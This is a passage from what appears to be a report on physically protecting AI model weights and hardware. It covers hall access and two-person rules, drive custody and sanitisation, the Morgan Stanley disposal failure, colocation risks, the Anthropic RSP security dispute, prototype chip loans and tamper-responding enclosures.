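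| Everyone else | Continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, with a log of all activities. This applies to vendors and even to SenL-4 staff | Escort for visitors |
| Doors | Vestibules at every entry and exit, with multi-factor authentication and tailgating sensors | Vestibule or turnstile at the building entrance; badge and biometric check at the hall |
| Vetting | Detailed disclosure form, interviews with the person and their referees, new screening every 13 months | Each employer decides |

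The right-hand column is based on the university rules and Coram's description, so the best commercial halls may be stricter than it suggests. The vestibule rule is awkward for hardware because it covers every exit, so a door big enough for a rack needs a vestibule that can hold one.

The two-person rule is expensive. Keeping two people in a hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. All of them need top-tier vetting to work there unescorted. The draft leaves unclear whether a vendor and one escort count as two authorised people. A cautious site would send two SenL-5 holders with the vendor, because a lone escort would have no witness.

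Two insiders can still work together. NIST's commentary on a related control recommends rotating people's duties to make this harder, and a small calculation shows how much rotation helps. Suppose ten people are qualified, two of them want to steal, and the site draws a pair at random for each shift:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 possible pairs

The two thieves will share about one shift in 45, or four or five shifts out of 200. Rotation therefore doesn't prevent the theft, but the thieves can't choose the date. If the site announces each pair only at the start of the shift, the thieves will also struggle to have a driver waiting outside.

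Dual authorisation means that the system carries out certain actions only after two people approve them. The SL5 draft emphasises operations on weights and encryption keys, and requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on weights. The organisation chooses which other actions to cover. Releasing a drive from the hall is an obvious one, although the draft doesn't mention it.

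Vetting is probably the weakest part of the scheme. The disclosure form copies the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against a state's intelligence service. Continuous monitoring is meant to help, and NIST cites evidence that some insider crimes follow a period of visible resentment or conflict with colleagues. But many resentful employees never steal anything, and using personnel records this way raises privacy problems that need legal review.

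### One failed drive, from fault ticket to certificate

A removal procedure has to let broken parts out several times a day without letting good ones out. For example, a hypothetical hall with 100 racks, 18 compute trays per rack and five drives per tray has 9,000 drives in use.

| Step | Who acts | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Fault ticket | Monitoring software opens it and the shift leader confirms it | Rack 31, tray 7, drive 4821 |
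| Replacement | The storeroom clerk issues one spare | Drive 7710, issued for this ticket |
| Swap | The technician changes the drive while a second person watches | Both read both serial numbers aloud and sign; drive 4821 goes into a numbered, sealed bag |
| Release | The custody manager, who took no part in the swap, issues a pass | Drive 4821, its destination, and an expiry time two hours away |
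| Exit | The guard reads the number on the drive and compares it with the pass on screen | Time, bag number, guard's name; the pass is now void |
| Destruction | Two employees destroy the drive in a locked room on site | Serial number, method, machine used, names and signatures |
| Closing | The inventory manager compares the certificate with the ticket | Drive 4821 changes from "awaiting destruction" to "destroyed" |

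The main safeguard is that different people approve a drive's release, carry the drive and check it at the door. A technician who also approved passes could issue one for any drive in the hall. The guard checks the pass on screen because a printed one could be forged, and each pass works only once so that it can't cover a second drive.

The guard often can't read a dead drive's serial number electronically and has to rely on the label, which someone could move to another drive. The second person at the rack therefore has to see the label on the drive as it comes out of the slot, and the bag has to stay sealed from then on.

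After the swap, the site's drives should add up as follows:

9,000 installed + 179 spare + 16 awaiting destruction + 205 destroyed = 9,400 delivered

If staff expect 9,400 drives and count 9,399, one is missing. A correct count doesn't prove that everything is there, because someone could have swapped a drive that held weights for a worthless one. Staff therefore also compare serial numbers.

When a count shows a drive missing, the custody manager stops all releases and a different pair of employees counts again. If the drive is still missing, investigators start with everyone who entered since the last correct count. That may be a dozen people if drives are counted at the end of each shift, but it could be everyone who worked there if they are counted yearly. Meanwhile, the owner assumes somebody has the drive and finds out what was on it, whether it was encrypted and who could get the key.

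Some mismatches turn out to be clerical. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against Morgan Stanley's brokerage firm, describes one. In 2017 a contractor destroyed 61 of the firm's servers, containing 244 drives. The serial numbers on the destruction certificate didn't match the firm's records, which suggested a break in the chain of custody.

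Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. Since the drives no longer existed, the firm had to get information from the manufacturers to show that the drives had been its own. A site can avoid this by deciding at delivery which number to use and destroying a drive only after that number matches.

### Erasing, destroying or sending away

NIST's guide to getting rid of data on storage media is SP 800-88. Its current edition is Revision 2, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025 to replace the 2014 version. In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three methods:

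- Clear: overwrite all the storage that a user can reach. This stops someone with ordinary tools.
- Purge: use commands or techniques that make recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy: make recovery infeasible for the same laboratory, and leave the drive unable to store anything.

Clearing is risky for the flash drives in AI servers, because they contain spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can reach only 900. The other 124 could hold about an eighth of a one-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Repeating the overwrite many times, as some organisations used to do, achieves very little. Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong field, doesn't reliably erase flash memory.

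The most convenient way to purge a drive is cryptographic erase, in which the drive deletes the key to its encrypted data, typically in a fraction of a second. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it if sensitive data was stored on the drive before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Someone with a surviving backup of the key could also still decrypt the data.

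A failed drive may not accept any of these commands, so destroying it can be the only option. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because these techniques may stop working as storage becomes denser. That leaves melting, burning and complete disintegration, but few data centres have a furnace. A reasonable compromise is to shred the drive on site under two people's supervision and then send the fragments to an incinerator. Anyone who intercepted the fragments would find it much harder to recover data from them than from an intact drive.

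The final edition contains less of this detail. According to NIST's notice on *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 replaces specific techniques, apart from cryptographic erase, with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency, or another standard that the organisation approves. An operator therefore has to choose one of these and look up its type of drive there.

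Purging a healthy drive and reusing it on site is cheap if the drive was encrypted from the start, and it involves no transport. A drive that held weights and no longer responds should be destroyed before it leaves the site. An outside contractor may have better equipment, but every driver and warehouse on the way becomes part of the chain of custody, so sending intact drives out makes sense mainly when staff have already purged them.

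A manufacturer may want a failed drive back before it gives a refund or replacement under warranty. The draft treats a drive as outside the owner's control if the owner exchanges it under warranty and won't get it back. If staff can't erase the drive first, the owner should give up the refund or rely on a contract, negotiated in advance, that lets the owner keep failed drives.

A faulty accelerator board's main memory empties when it loses power, but the board may still contain small chips that retain settings or firmware. The owner can ask the vendor for a "statement of volatility" that lists them. The larger risk is that an insider reports a working board as broken so that it leaves with a genuine pass. The site can have a second person repeat the fault test, and the inventory manager should keep each repair record open until the board with the same serial number comes back or the manufacturer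 confirms a replacement.

The destruction certificate should give the drive's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, how staff verified the result, and who signed for it. Certificates show which drives were sanitised, but Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that even a perfect file of them doesn't show whether any drives are missing unless the owner also recorded each drive when it arrived and when it left its last place of use.

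### Hardware that insiders and contractors resold

The US Navy contractor case in RAND's follow-up study is a clear example of insider theft. An exit check might have caught some of it, and regularly comparing serial numbers should have revealed the losses before they grew so large. The Morgan Stanley case is more complicated, because the firm handed the hardware over and paid for its removal. Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC order.

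In 2016 the firm closed its two main data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. It hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to take away 8,000 backup tapes and about 4,900 devices, including storage arrays with some 1,000 hard drives. Under the contract, a specialist firm was to wipe and resell the devices, and the client was to receive inventories and certificates of destruction.

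Early in the project, the moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling devices to another firm without telling Morgan Stanley. The buyer understood that the devices had already been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it confirmed only that it had taken possession of the drives and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, but nobody there read them. Morgan Stanley kept paying the moving company's charges for wiping.

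The firm had several chances to notice. It had direct access to the specialist's tracking database, but nobody was monitoring it when new entries stopped. In March 2017 the firm learned of problems with the moving company's records, but two months later it lowered the company's risk rating from moderate to low.

The firm discovered the resale in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the drives at an online auction and could read the firm's data. In June 2021 the firm obtained 14 more drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. The only evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed is an email from the buyer that mentions a different lot number.

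The firm also couldn't find 42 devices in a separate clear-out of branch offices. The devices could encrypt their data, but the firm didn't turn the feature on until 2018, and a software flaw meant that it then protected only new data. Cryptographic erase would have been unsafe on these devices for the reason given in the NIST draft.

Morgan Stanley also ignored its own policy, which advised against moving several drives from the same array together unless the transport was secure. The arrays spread data across many drives, so a thief needed most of them, in the right order, to read anything. The movers took whole shelves with the drives still in place. Model weights spread over many drives would need the same precaution.

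The SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) announced the penalty and reported that about 15 million customers were affected. E-Scrap News, a trade publication, also reported a $60 million fine from the US Treasury and a $68.2 million legal settlement, which brought the total to over $163 million. Morgan Stanley could probably have avoided much of this if one employee had compared each certificate with the inventory before approving the invoice. The contract could also have banned changing subcontractors without written consent.

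### Neighbours in a colocation site

Colocation facilities make up over 90 per cent of public data centres and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). A company in one of these facilities may train a model one rack away from a competitor's machines, and landlords rarely advertise who the other tenants are. Technicians, many of them local contractors hired for short periods, swap servers constantly. Shah and Feldman argue that a technician or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or replace a component with an altered one.

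Their argument rests more on opportunity than on known cases. They open with the 2024 closure of a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming, where officials feared surveillance of a nearby missile base rather than of another tenant's racks. But the opportunity is real, and a successful implant might never become public. They consider tampering easier abroad, where US regulators have little influence and much of the new construction is happening.

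A US rule from January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. The tenant therefore has to get its protection through the lease. At a minimum, the lease needs to provide a locked cage around the tenant's racks with its own cameras, and let the landlord's technicians in only with a ticket the tenant has approved. It also needs an exception for emergencies such as a water leak, with a count of everything in the cage after any emergency entry.

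Controlling removals also requires cooperation. The tenant can send the landlord's guard a list of the serial numbers that may leave that day, but this only works if the landlord stops every item that isn't on a tenant's list, including items belonging to tenants who would prefer not to submit lists.

The SL5 rules are impractical in a shared hall because the AI laboratory would have to continuously escort every technician working for a neighbouring tenant. To meet them in a colocation site, a laboratory realistically has to rent an entire room with its own entrance.

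### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

When a laboratory rents machines from a cloud provider, the provider's employees control the building, the doors and the hardware. This arrangement led to a public argument about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety and security commitments that grow stricter as its models become more capable.

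The argument began with an online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The post argues that a company's weights are no more secure than its computing provider. Anthropic had committed itself, with some ambiguity, to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post takes these to include teams at the companies that host its weights. Since Anthropic probably couldn't withstand those teams, the post concludes that it was probably breaking its own policy.

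An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope, and that an update of 14 May 2025 was supposed to make this clear. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The critic answered that treating almost everyone at a cloud provider as an insider stretches the word, but conceded that the reading wasn't wholly inconsistent. Anthropic's reading seems to fit the definition, but it means that the commitment didn't cover some of the people best placed to take the weights.

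They also disagreed about how likely such an attack is. The employee doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve one. The critic called the scenario not particularly likely but not implausible.

Another reply argued that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. Its example was AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed without any means for its own staff to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the system that would undermine that claim. The critic pointed to a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware and thought a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights from a typical rack while it was running.

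These two claims can both be true, since the first concerns employees using the system as AWS built it and the second involves a team with the tools and time to take the machine apart. Thiergart and colleagues lend the critic some support by noting that the security models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. But the critic hasn't shown that such a team could work on the right rack for long enough unnoticed. That depends on the site's escorts, cameras and removal checks, which the discussion hardly covers.

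Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also left a note on the post. The critic wasn't sure how to interpret it but thought it was probably valuable context. The dispute is about the wording of an older version of the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten it, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026.

Outsiders can't tell how well the weights are physically protected without knowing which halls hold them, how many of the provider's employees can enter, and what Anthropic's contracts let it inspect. The contracts may matter most. A two-person rule run by the provider can stop one dishonest technician, but the provider's executives could suspend it. That would be harder if Anthropic's own staff guarded the door or received the entry logs directly.

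## Guarding prototypes and engineering samples

Erasing a drive removes most of what an intelligence service could want from it, but erasure does not protect a prototype chip, whose value lies in its design.

Prototypes are also harder to keep in one place. Only a few dozen samples of a new accelerator may exist, yet designers, test engineers, software developers and outside partners need to handle them before launch. Their built-in protection is often weaker. Intel says its engineering samples often have more features than the production chips, so that customers can evaluate and test them. Developers may also leave debugging ports open, which let an engineer pause a chip and inspect its contents, and may not have installed the final security keys. The owner therefore can't rely on the chip's built-in protection and has to know where the chip is.

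Most of the secrecy is temporary, since a competitor can buy the chip once it goes on sale. That makes strict rules easier to justify to busy engineers. Samples with open ports should be protected for longer, because they could help someone look for weaknesses in the production version.

### From first silicon to the last return

The first chips that a factory makes from a new design are called first silicon. They arrive on wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, and some of the chips don't work. If a wafer holds 60 chips and only 38 work, the owner still has to account for all 60, because a competitor can learn nearly as much about the design from a faulty chip as from a working one. Each chip needs its own number from the start, ideally stored inside the chip as well as printed on it.

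In the next stage, called bring-up, engineers power the chip for the first time, look for faults and get software running on it. Bring-up should happen in a locked laboratory with restrictions on cameras. A named custodian is responsible for the samples, signs each one out to a particular engineer and counts them all at the end of the day. Engineers move samples between test boards many times a week, so signing one out should take only a few seconds, or they will stop doing it. The custodian also records the samples that engineers cut open or burn out, and keeps the remains until two people have destroyed them.

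The samples then go to partners, who need them to build servers and adapt software before launch. Intel lends its samples, including those of its Xeon server processors, to computer makers and software companies under a non-disclosure or special loan agreement. It remains the sole owner of the samples and doesn't offer them to the public.

A loan agreement should name a custodian at the partner and the laboratory where the sample will stay. It should also give the owner the right to inspect it, set a short deadline for reporting a loss, and fix a date for return or witnessed destruction. When a sample comes back, the owner should power it up and read its internal number, because a partner could return a different chip in an identical package. If the sample no longer works, the owner has to compare its markings and photographs with the original record, which is weaker evidence.

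### What the car industry requires

Carmakers have long had to lend secret prototypes to other companies and have published rules for doing so. The rules are part of TISAX, a scheme for checking the information security of suppliers. Auditors assess a supplier's site against a catalogue called the ISA, and the site receives a label that other companies in the industry accept. *10 Years of TISAX* (Magić, 2026), published by the association that runs the scheme, reports that auditors have assessed more than 21,000 locations, though not all of them for prototypes.

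*Mindestanforderungen zum Prototypenschutz* (2018), from the German car industry association VDA, sets out the basic rules for protecting prototypes. They cover vehicles, components and parts that the manufacturer hasn't yet shown to the public and has classified as needing high or very high protection. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) TISAX 6.0.3* (2026) reproduces similar controls from the current edition of the TISAX catalogue. The last column below gives a judgement of how well each rule would work for chips.

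| Subject | What the car industry requires | Use for chip samples |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Solid walls that resist ordinary tools; an alarm linked to a certified guard service, or guards at all hours | Carries over |
| View from outside | Nobody unauthorised can see the prototype, even through an open door | Useful for boards, racks and screens; the outside of a packaged chip reveals little |
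| Visitors | Registration, and a signed promise of secrecy before entry | Carries over |
| Other customers' projects | Physical separation, for which VDA accepts movable screens or curtains | Too weak for something that fits in a pocket; needs locked rooms or cabinets |
| Cameras | Approval for every recording, secure storage and deletion of images, rules for phones | Carries over, and should include X-ray and microscope images |
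| Transport | Carriers that the customer has approved; protection from view, photography and access | Carries over, alongside the usual carrier checks |
| Storage | Only in places that the customer has approved | Carries over, with regular counts |
| Test use | Camouflage, approved test grounds, and instructions for a breakdown, accident or theft on the road | Replace the test grounds with a list of approved laboratories, and add instructions for a lost sample |

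VDA says its test rules don't apply to components, so applying them to chips would extend them beyond their intended use. But its rule on subcontractors needs no adaptation. A supplier must get the customer's approval before passing a prototype to another company, and must obtain proof that the other company meets the security requirements. This would cover a partner who wants to send a sample chip to an outside laboratory for testing.

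The current controls are weakest at tracking individual items, perhaps because people would easily notice a missing car. The next edition, ISA2027, adds controls for tracing protected vehicles and parts throughout their lifecycle, and for disposing of them or returning them as the customer requires. Magić calls it the largest revision of the prototype rules since they were introduced. These two additions are probably more useful for chips than anything in the table.

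ISA2027 also reduces the prototype labels to two. According to a preliminary account by the auditing company DQS, the Basic label covers a supplier's processes and staff, and the Facilities label also covers the physical protection of its sites. Anyone lending hardware to a supplier would want it to have the Facilities label.

The new edition applies to assessments ordered from 1 January 2027. According to *ISA2027 Webinar Series and Redline Document available* (Magić, 2026), suppliers who order earlier can still open an initial assessment under the old edition until March 2027, and labels remain valid for three years. Some sites could therefore hold a valid label into 2030 without an auditor having checked how they trace prototypes, so customers have to ask which edition the auditor used.

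TISAX is a car-industry scheme, so a company that builds AI servers may have no other reason to join it. An accelerator developer can get much of the benefit by copying the relevant controls into its loan agreements and sending its own inspectors.

### Stolen hardware at Apple and copied files at Google

In 2018 Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's unreleased self-driving car, removed equipment from one of the project's laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Apple engineer arrested on his way to China* (2018) reports that entry records and camera footage showed him entering the laboratories on 28 April. He left less than an hour later with a keyboard, some cables and a large box. It was late on a Saturday night, according to SecurityWeek, and he was on paternity leave.

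Zhang at first denied taking anything but later admitted taking two circuit boards and a server, according to the criminal complaint. It is unclear whether the boards were prototypes. The complaint also says that colleagues showed him a "proprietary chip" during the visit (Taipei Times, 2018).

Apple began investigating after Zhang told his supervisor that he was resigning to join a Chinese electric car company and the supervisor called security. Investigators found that he had also downloaded a large amount of confidential material and sent company data wirelessly to his wife's computer. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. JURIST's *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets* (2022) says the indictment concerned a 25-page document of circuit board designs, so the prosecution centred on a copied file even though he had also carried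 hardware out of the building.

The cameras and entry records gave Apple good evidence, but they didn't stop him. Suspending his laboratory access while he was on leave would probably have kept him out that night, unless a colleague let him in. A guard at the exit could also have opened the box and asked for a sign-out record. A two-person rule would have been less certain to help, because colleagues willing to show him a chip might not have questioned him about a box. Without a daily count of the equipment, Apple might have discovered the loss much later if he hadn't resigned.

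None of these controls would have helped Google against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who took only information. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential material, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material covered Google's own accelerators (TPUs), GPUs and networking hardware, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

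Ding's job was to write software that made GPUs more efficient, so he presumably needed some of this material, but probably not all of it. Limiting each engineer to the design files for their current task would have reduced what he could take, and an alert for unusual copying might have caught him earlier. Keeping every accelerator in a locked laboratory would not have prevented Google from losing the designs.

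RAND's follow-up study of AI know-how, or "algorithmic insights", deals with this kind of loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that developers can keep model weights on a few central servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can leak one by talking at a conference or leaving a screen visible. The experts they consulted thought attacks through people were highly feasible even for amateurs.

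Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole and few machines store it. They define five insight security levels, with compartmentalisation getting stricter from the second level upwards. The third introduces formal data classification and a programme against insider threats. The top two involve shielded, isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, which would greatly change how a laboratory works. These levels supplement RAND's levels for weights, and a developer can reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

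The report is about algorithms rather than chip designs, but compartmentalisation would suit prototypes well. A partner designing a cooling system may need only a dummy with the right dimensions and heat output. A partner adapting software may be able to use a chip remotely while it stays in the owner's laboratory. Lending fewer samples leaves the owner with fewer to track, although remote users can still learn a good deal about how the chip performs.

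### Engineering samples for sale

Some engineering samples end up on the open market despite the loan agreements. In a 2021 blog post, Partridge, who had an Intel sample himself, counted 97 listings for "intel engineering sample" and 11 for the AMD equivalent. He suggested the difference might reflect Intel's larger market share, weak corporate security, or both.

Listings are poor evidence of how many samples leaked before launch. A single seller may have many chips, some listings may be fake, and a sample that appears years after launch is of little use to a competitor. The count also covers general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators. Still, the listings suggest that banning resale in a contract isn't enough to get every sample back.

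Some buyers don't know they have bought an engineering sample. On Intel's support forum, a user called lifeofgold complained that people were buying samples on eBay and blaming Intel when the chips didn't work as expected. Intel replied that the samples were its property and not for resale. Intel also has an identification program that warns users when their processor appears to be a sample and tells them to contact the seller.

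Contacting the seller might get the buyer a refund, but the manufacturer still wouldn't know which partner let the chip go. A manufacturer that has recorded every loan by number could buy a resold sample, read its number and find out who last signed for it. It could then stop lending to that partner. Checking for overdue samples every month would be better still, because the people who handled them would be easier to reach and more likely to remember where they went.

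### Twenty samples and one overdue

Suppose a chip developer lends twenty samples to four partners, five to each, and wants them all back by 30 October. On that day the record looks like this:

| Partner | Samples lent | Samples accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 returned |
| B | 6 to 10 | 6, 7, 8 and 9 returned; 10 destroyed in front of two witnesses |
| C | 11 to 15 | 11, 12, 14 and 15 returned |
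| D | 16 to 20 | 13, 16, 17, 19 and 20 returned |

The totals show that one sample is missing:

18 returned + 1 destroyed + 1 missing = 20 lent

An owner who only counted would blame partner C, which returned four samples instead of five. The numbers show that the missing one is sample 18, which the owner had lent to D. To find out who had it last, the owner needs its full history:

| Date | What happened to sample 18 | Who signed |
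|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The owner lends it to D | The owner's custodian and D's custodian |
| 14 September | D exchanges it for C's sample 13 for a joint test, with the owner's approval | Both partners' custodians |
| 21 September | C's custodian issues it to a test engineer | C's custodian and the engineer |
| 9 October | It starts up in C's laboratory, and the owner renews its permission to run for 30 days | Automatic entry |
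| 30 October | It doesn't come back | The owner's custodian |

The test engineer at C was the last person to sign for it, and it was still in C's laboratory on 9 October. The owner should call C's custodian first and ask someone outside the engineer's team to search. Without the entry for 14 September, the owner would have spent the first few days questioning D.

Whether the owner can disable the sample depends on the firmware version, whether the debugging port is open, and whether the chip needs regular permission to run. The record should have included these details from the start. This chip does need regular permission, and its current permission expires on 8 November, so the owner can refuse to renew it. If the debugging port is open, a skilled holder may be able to get around the restriction.

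Disabling the sample wouldn't stop anyone from opening it and studying the circuit. If the launch is a year away, the owner should assume a competitor may have the design and decide whether to change any plans. If the chip goes on sale next week, the missing sample matters much less, unless its open port also exposes a weakness in the production version. In either case, C should get no more samples until it has explained what happened to this one.

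## Enclosures and seals that reveal or answer tampering

An inventory count won't reveal whether someone has opened a server that is still in its rack, or one that a partner has returned with the right serial number. The owner needs a casing that shows whether someone has opened it, or that destroys the secrets inside before an intruder can reach them.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Suppose an intruder wants to open a server and attach a recording device to its mainboard. Tamper resistance makes this harder. For example, if the maker has filled the casing with hard resin, the job may take hours. Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened the server. With a numbered seal over the edge of the lid, the intruder can work quickly but leaves the seal torn. Tamper response makes the server react to the intrusion, for example by erasing its encryption keys when the lid is lifted, so that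 the intruder can't read its data.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a measure "tamper-resistant" if it makes tampering too expensive for some of the relevant attackers but not all, and "tamper-proof" if none of them could defeat it. The same casing could be tamper-proof against one of RAND's amateurs with $1,000 but only tamper-resistant against a state agency with $1 billion.

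| Property | What it depends on | Where it can be enough | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Somebody noticing before the attacker finishes | A hall with guards a few minutes away | The attacker takes the machine away and opens it at leisure |
| Evidence | Regular inspection, and the power to act on the result | A machine the owner can check before trusting it again | Nobody looks, or the secret has gone by the time somebody does |
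| Response | Working sensors, a power supply and something worth erasing | Secrets in a place that nobody is watching | A fault sets it off and disables a healthy machine |

Tamper evidence does not help against theft, because the thief takes the seal along with the machine. It is much more useful against someone who plants a device in a server and wants the server to keep running, because the owner can stop using the server as soon as an inspector finds the damage.

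An automatic response can protect a secret when nobody is nearby, but it acts on whatever its sensors detect, and a cracked joint may register much like drilling. ISO/IEC (2015), a technical specification on physical security, treats sensors and responses as separate subjects, and an owner can also choose them separately. For example, a switch under the lid can alert the control room so that a guard can look before anything is lost. This works while the server is connected, but once a thief has unplugged it, only an automatic response inside the machine can protect the data.

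### The four physical levels of FIPS 140-3

Buyers can get an outside judgement of these properties for one kind of device, the cryptographic module, which holds keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. A module can be a single chip, a plug-in card or a separate box. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, sets four security levels for them. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates the results. US federal agencies must follow the standard, and companies may choose to adopt it.

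Its detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), part of a chip maker's guide to FIPS 140-3, summarises the physical ones:

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, and an opaque covering hides the module's inner workings |
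| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through its openings. Opening a removable cover or door triggers immediate erasure of unprotected keys. Seals have individual numbers. The module either has protection against abnormal conditions or passes tests under them |
| 4 | Detection and response cover the entire enclosure. The module must have built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

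Abnormal conditions are those outside the module's normal operating range, such as extreme temperatures or voltages. An attacker may create them on purpose, hoping the module will skip a security check.

For a machine that might leave the site, the most important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 module has to react when its door is opened, but a thief who cuts through a side wall might never disturb the sensors, and a thief with a workshop has time to try. Level 3 may be a sensible choice in a guarded hall, where an intruder probably wouldn't have that time.

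The levels apply separately to eleven areas, including software, authentication and self-tests, so a buyer worried about tampering should check the level for physical security. NIST also warns that conformance isn't enough to make a module secure. Its stated aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The gain from attacking a module that guards a frontier model could be enormous, and even a Level 4 certificate doesn't measure how much it would cost to defeat the module.

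ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) replaces the 2012 edition of the standard underlying FIPS 140-3. It adds some requirements, removes others, and has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition but also states that the latest edition applies, so a buyer should ask which edition the laboratory used.

A certificate for a chip doesn't extend to the server around it. AMD leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished product. A rack could therefore contain dozens of validated security chips in compute trays whose covers come off without tools, as the GB300's do.

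### How a tamper-responding module works

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, plug-in cards that hold keys and work with them, are the established example of tamper response. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a study of AI hardware, counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. They found little public information about how those devices protect themselves, but the general design works like this:

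1. The maker encloses the circuit board in a cover with a fine conductor running through it, as a winding line or a mesh.
2. A monitor inside the cover keeps measuring the conductor's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A battery powers the monitor when the card has no other supply.
3. A drill or blade that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading.
4. The monitor erases the master key, which exists in readable form only inside the cover.
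5. All the encrypted data is still there, but the intruder has no key to read it with.

The module erases the key because there isn't time to erase the data. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long, and a one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times as large. A drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second would need 200 seconds to overwrite the model, and an intruder could cut the power long before then.

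An attacker could still get past a mesh in other ways. Petrie and Aarne list additional sensors for radiation, lasers, sudden voltage changes, temperature and its rate of change. They also suggest using several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at a single point.

Any contract should address the module's battery. If the battery runs down in a warehouse, the module either loses its protection or, in a cautious design, erases its keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping hardware powered even during shipment. The owner also needs a backup of any key that protects irreplaceable data, because a faulty sensor could trigger the key's erasure and leave the data permanently unreadable. The backup needs to be held somewhere at least as secure as the module.

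Someone then has to find out that the module has reacted. If it only erased its keys, a technician might assume an ordinary fault, load new keys and put a compromised machine back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, and that staff investigate any accelerator that misses a signal. A thief who cut the cable would then trigger an investigation instead of suppressing an alarm.

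The IBM and Private Machines devices have no publicly known break, but Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. They add that an older IBM coprocessor was broken. In the best-known case, from 2001, Cambridge researchers extracted keys without opening the module's cover, by exploiting a flaw in its software, which a mesh does not protect against.

A small module of this kind also can't fully protect an AI server. The module can guard the key to the weights, but the accelerators need the weights in readable form to compute with them. An attack on a running accelerator leaves the module's cover intact and doesn't trigger its sensors.

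### Covers that produce the key, and radio inside the case

Immler and colleagues described a way to do without the battery in 2018. No two covers come out of the factory exactly alike, so when the machine starts, a circuit measures the cover's electrical properties and calculates the key from them. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. If someone drills through the cover while the machine is in a warehouse, the next measurement will be different and the machine won't be able to reproduce the key.

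Engineers call an object used in this way a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The term also appears on data sheets for chips that derive a key from tiny differences in their own memory cells. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Immler, point out that these chips don't protect anything around them. A buyer who wants tamper protection has to ask whether the key comes from the enclosure.

While the machine is running, the key is in its memory, so the circuit switches to monitoring the cover and deletes the key if the cover changes. Monitoring is necessary because deriving a key may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while active sensing can respond in milliseconds. The designer also has to make the key calculation tolerant enough to work on a warm day and after some ageing, but strict enough to fail if the cover has a small hole.

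A PUF cover is well suited to protecting data that is specific to one owner. It is less convincing as a way to stop a stolen accelerator from running, because the key would have to unlock something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne observe that attackers who obtained that firmware once could use it on all their machines, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

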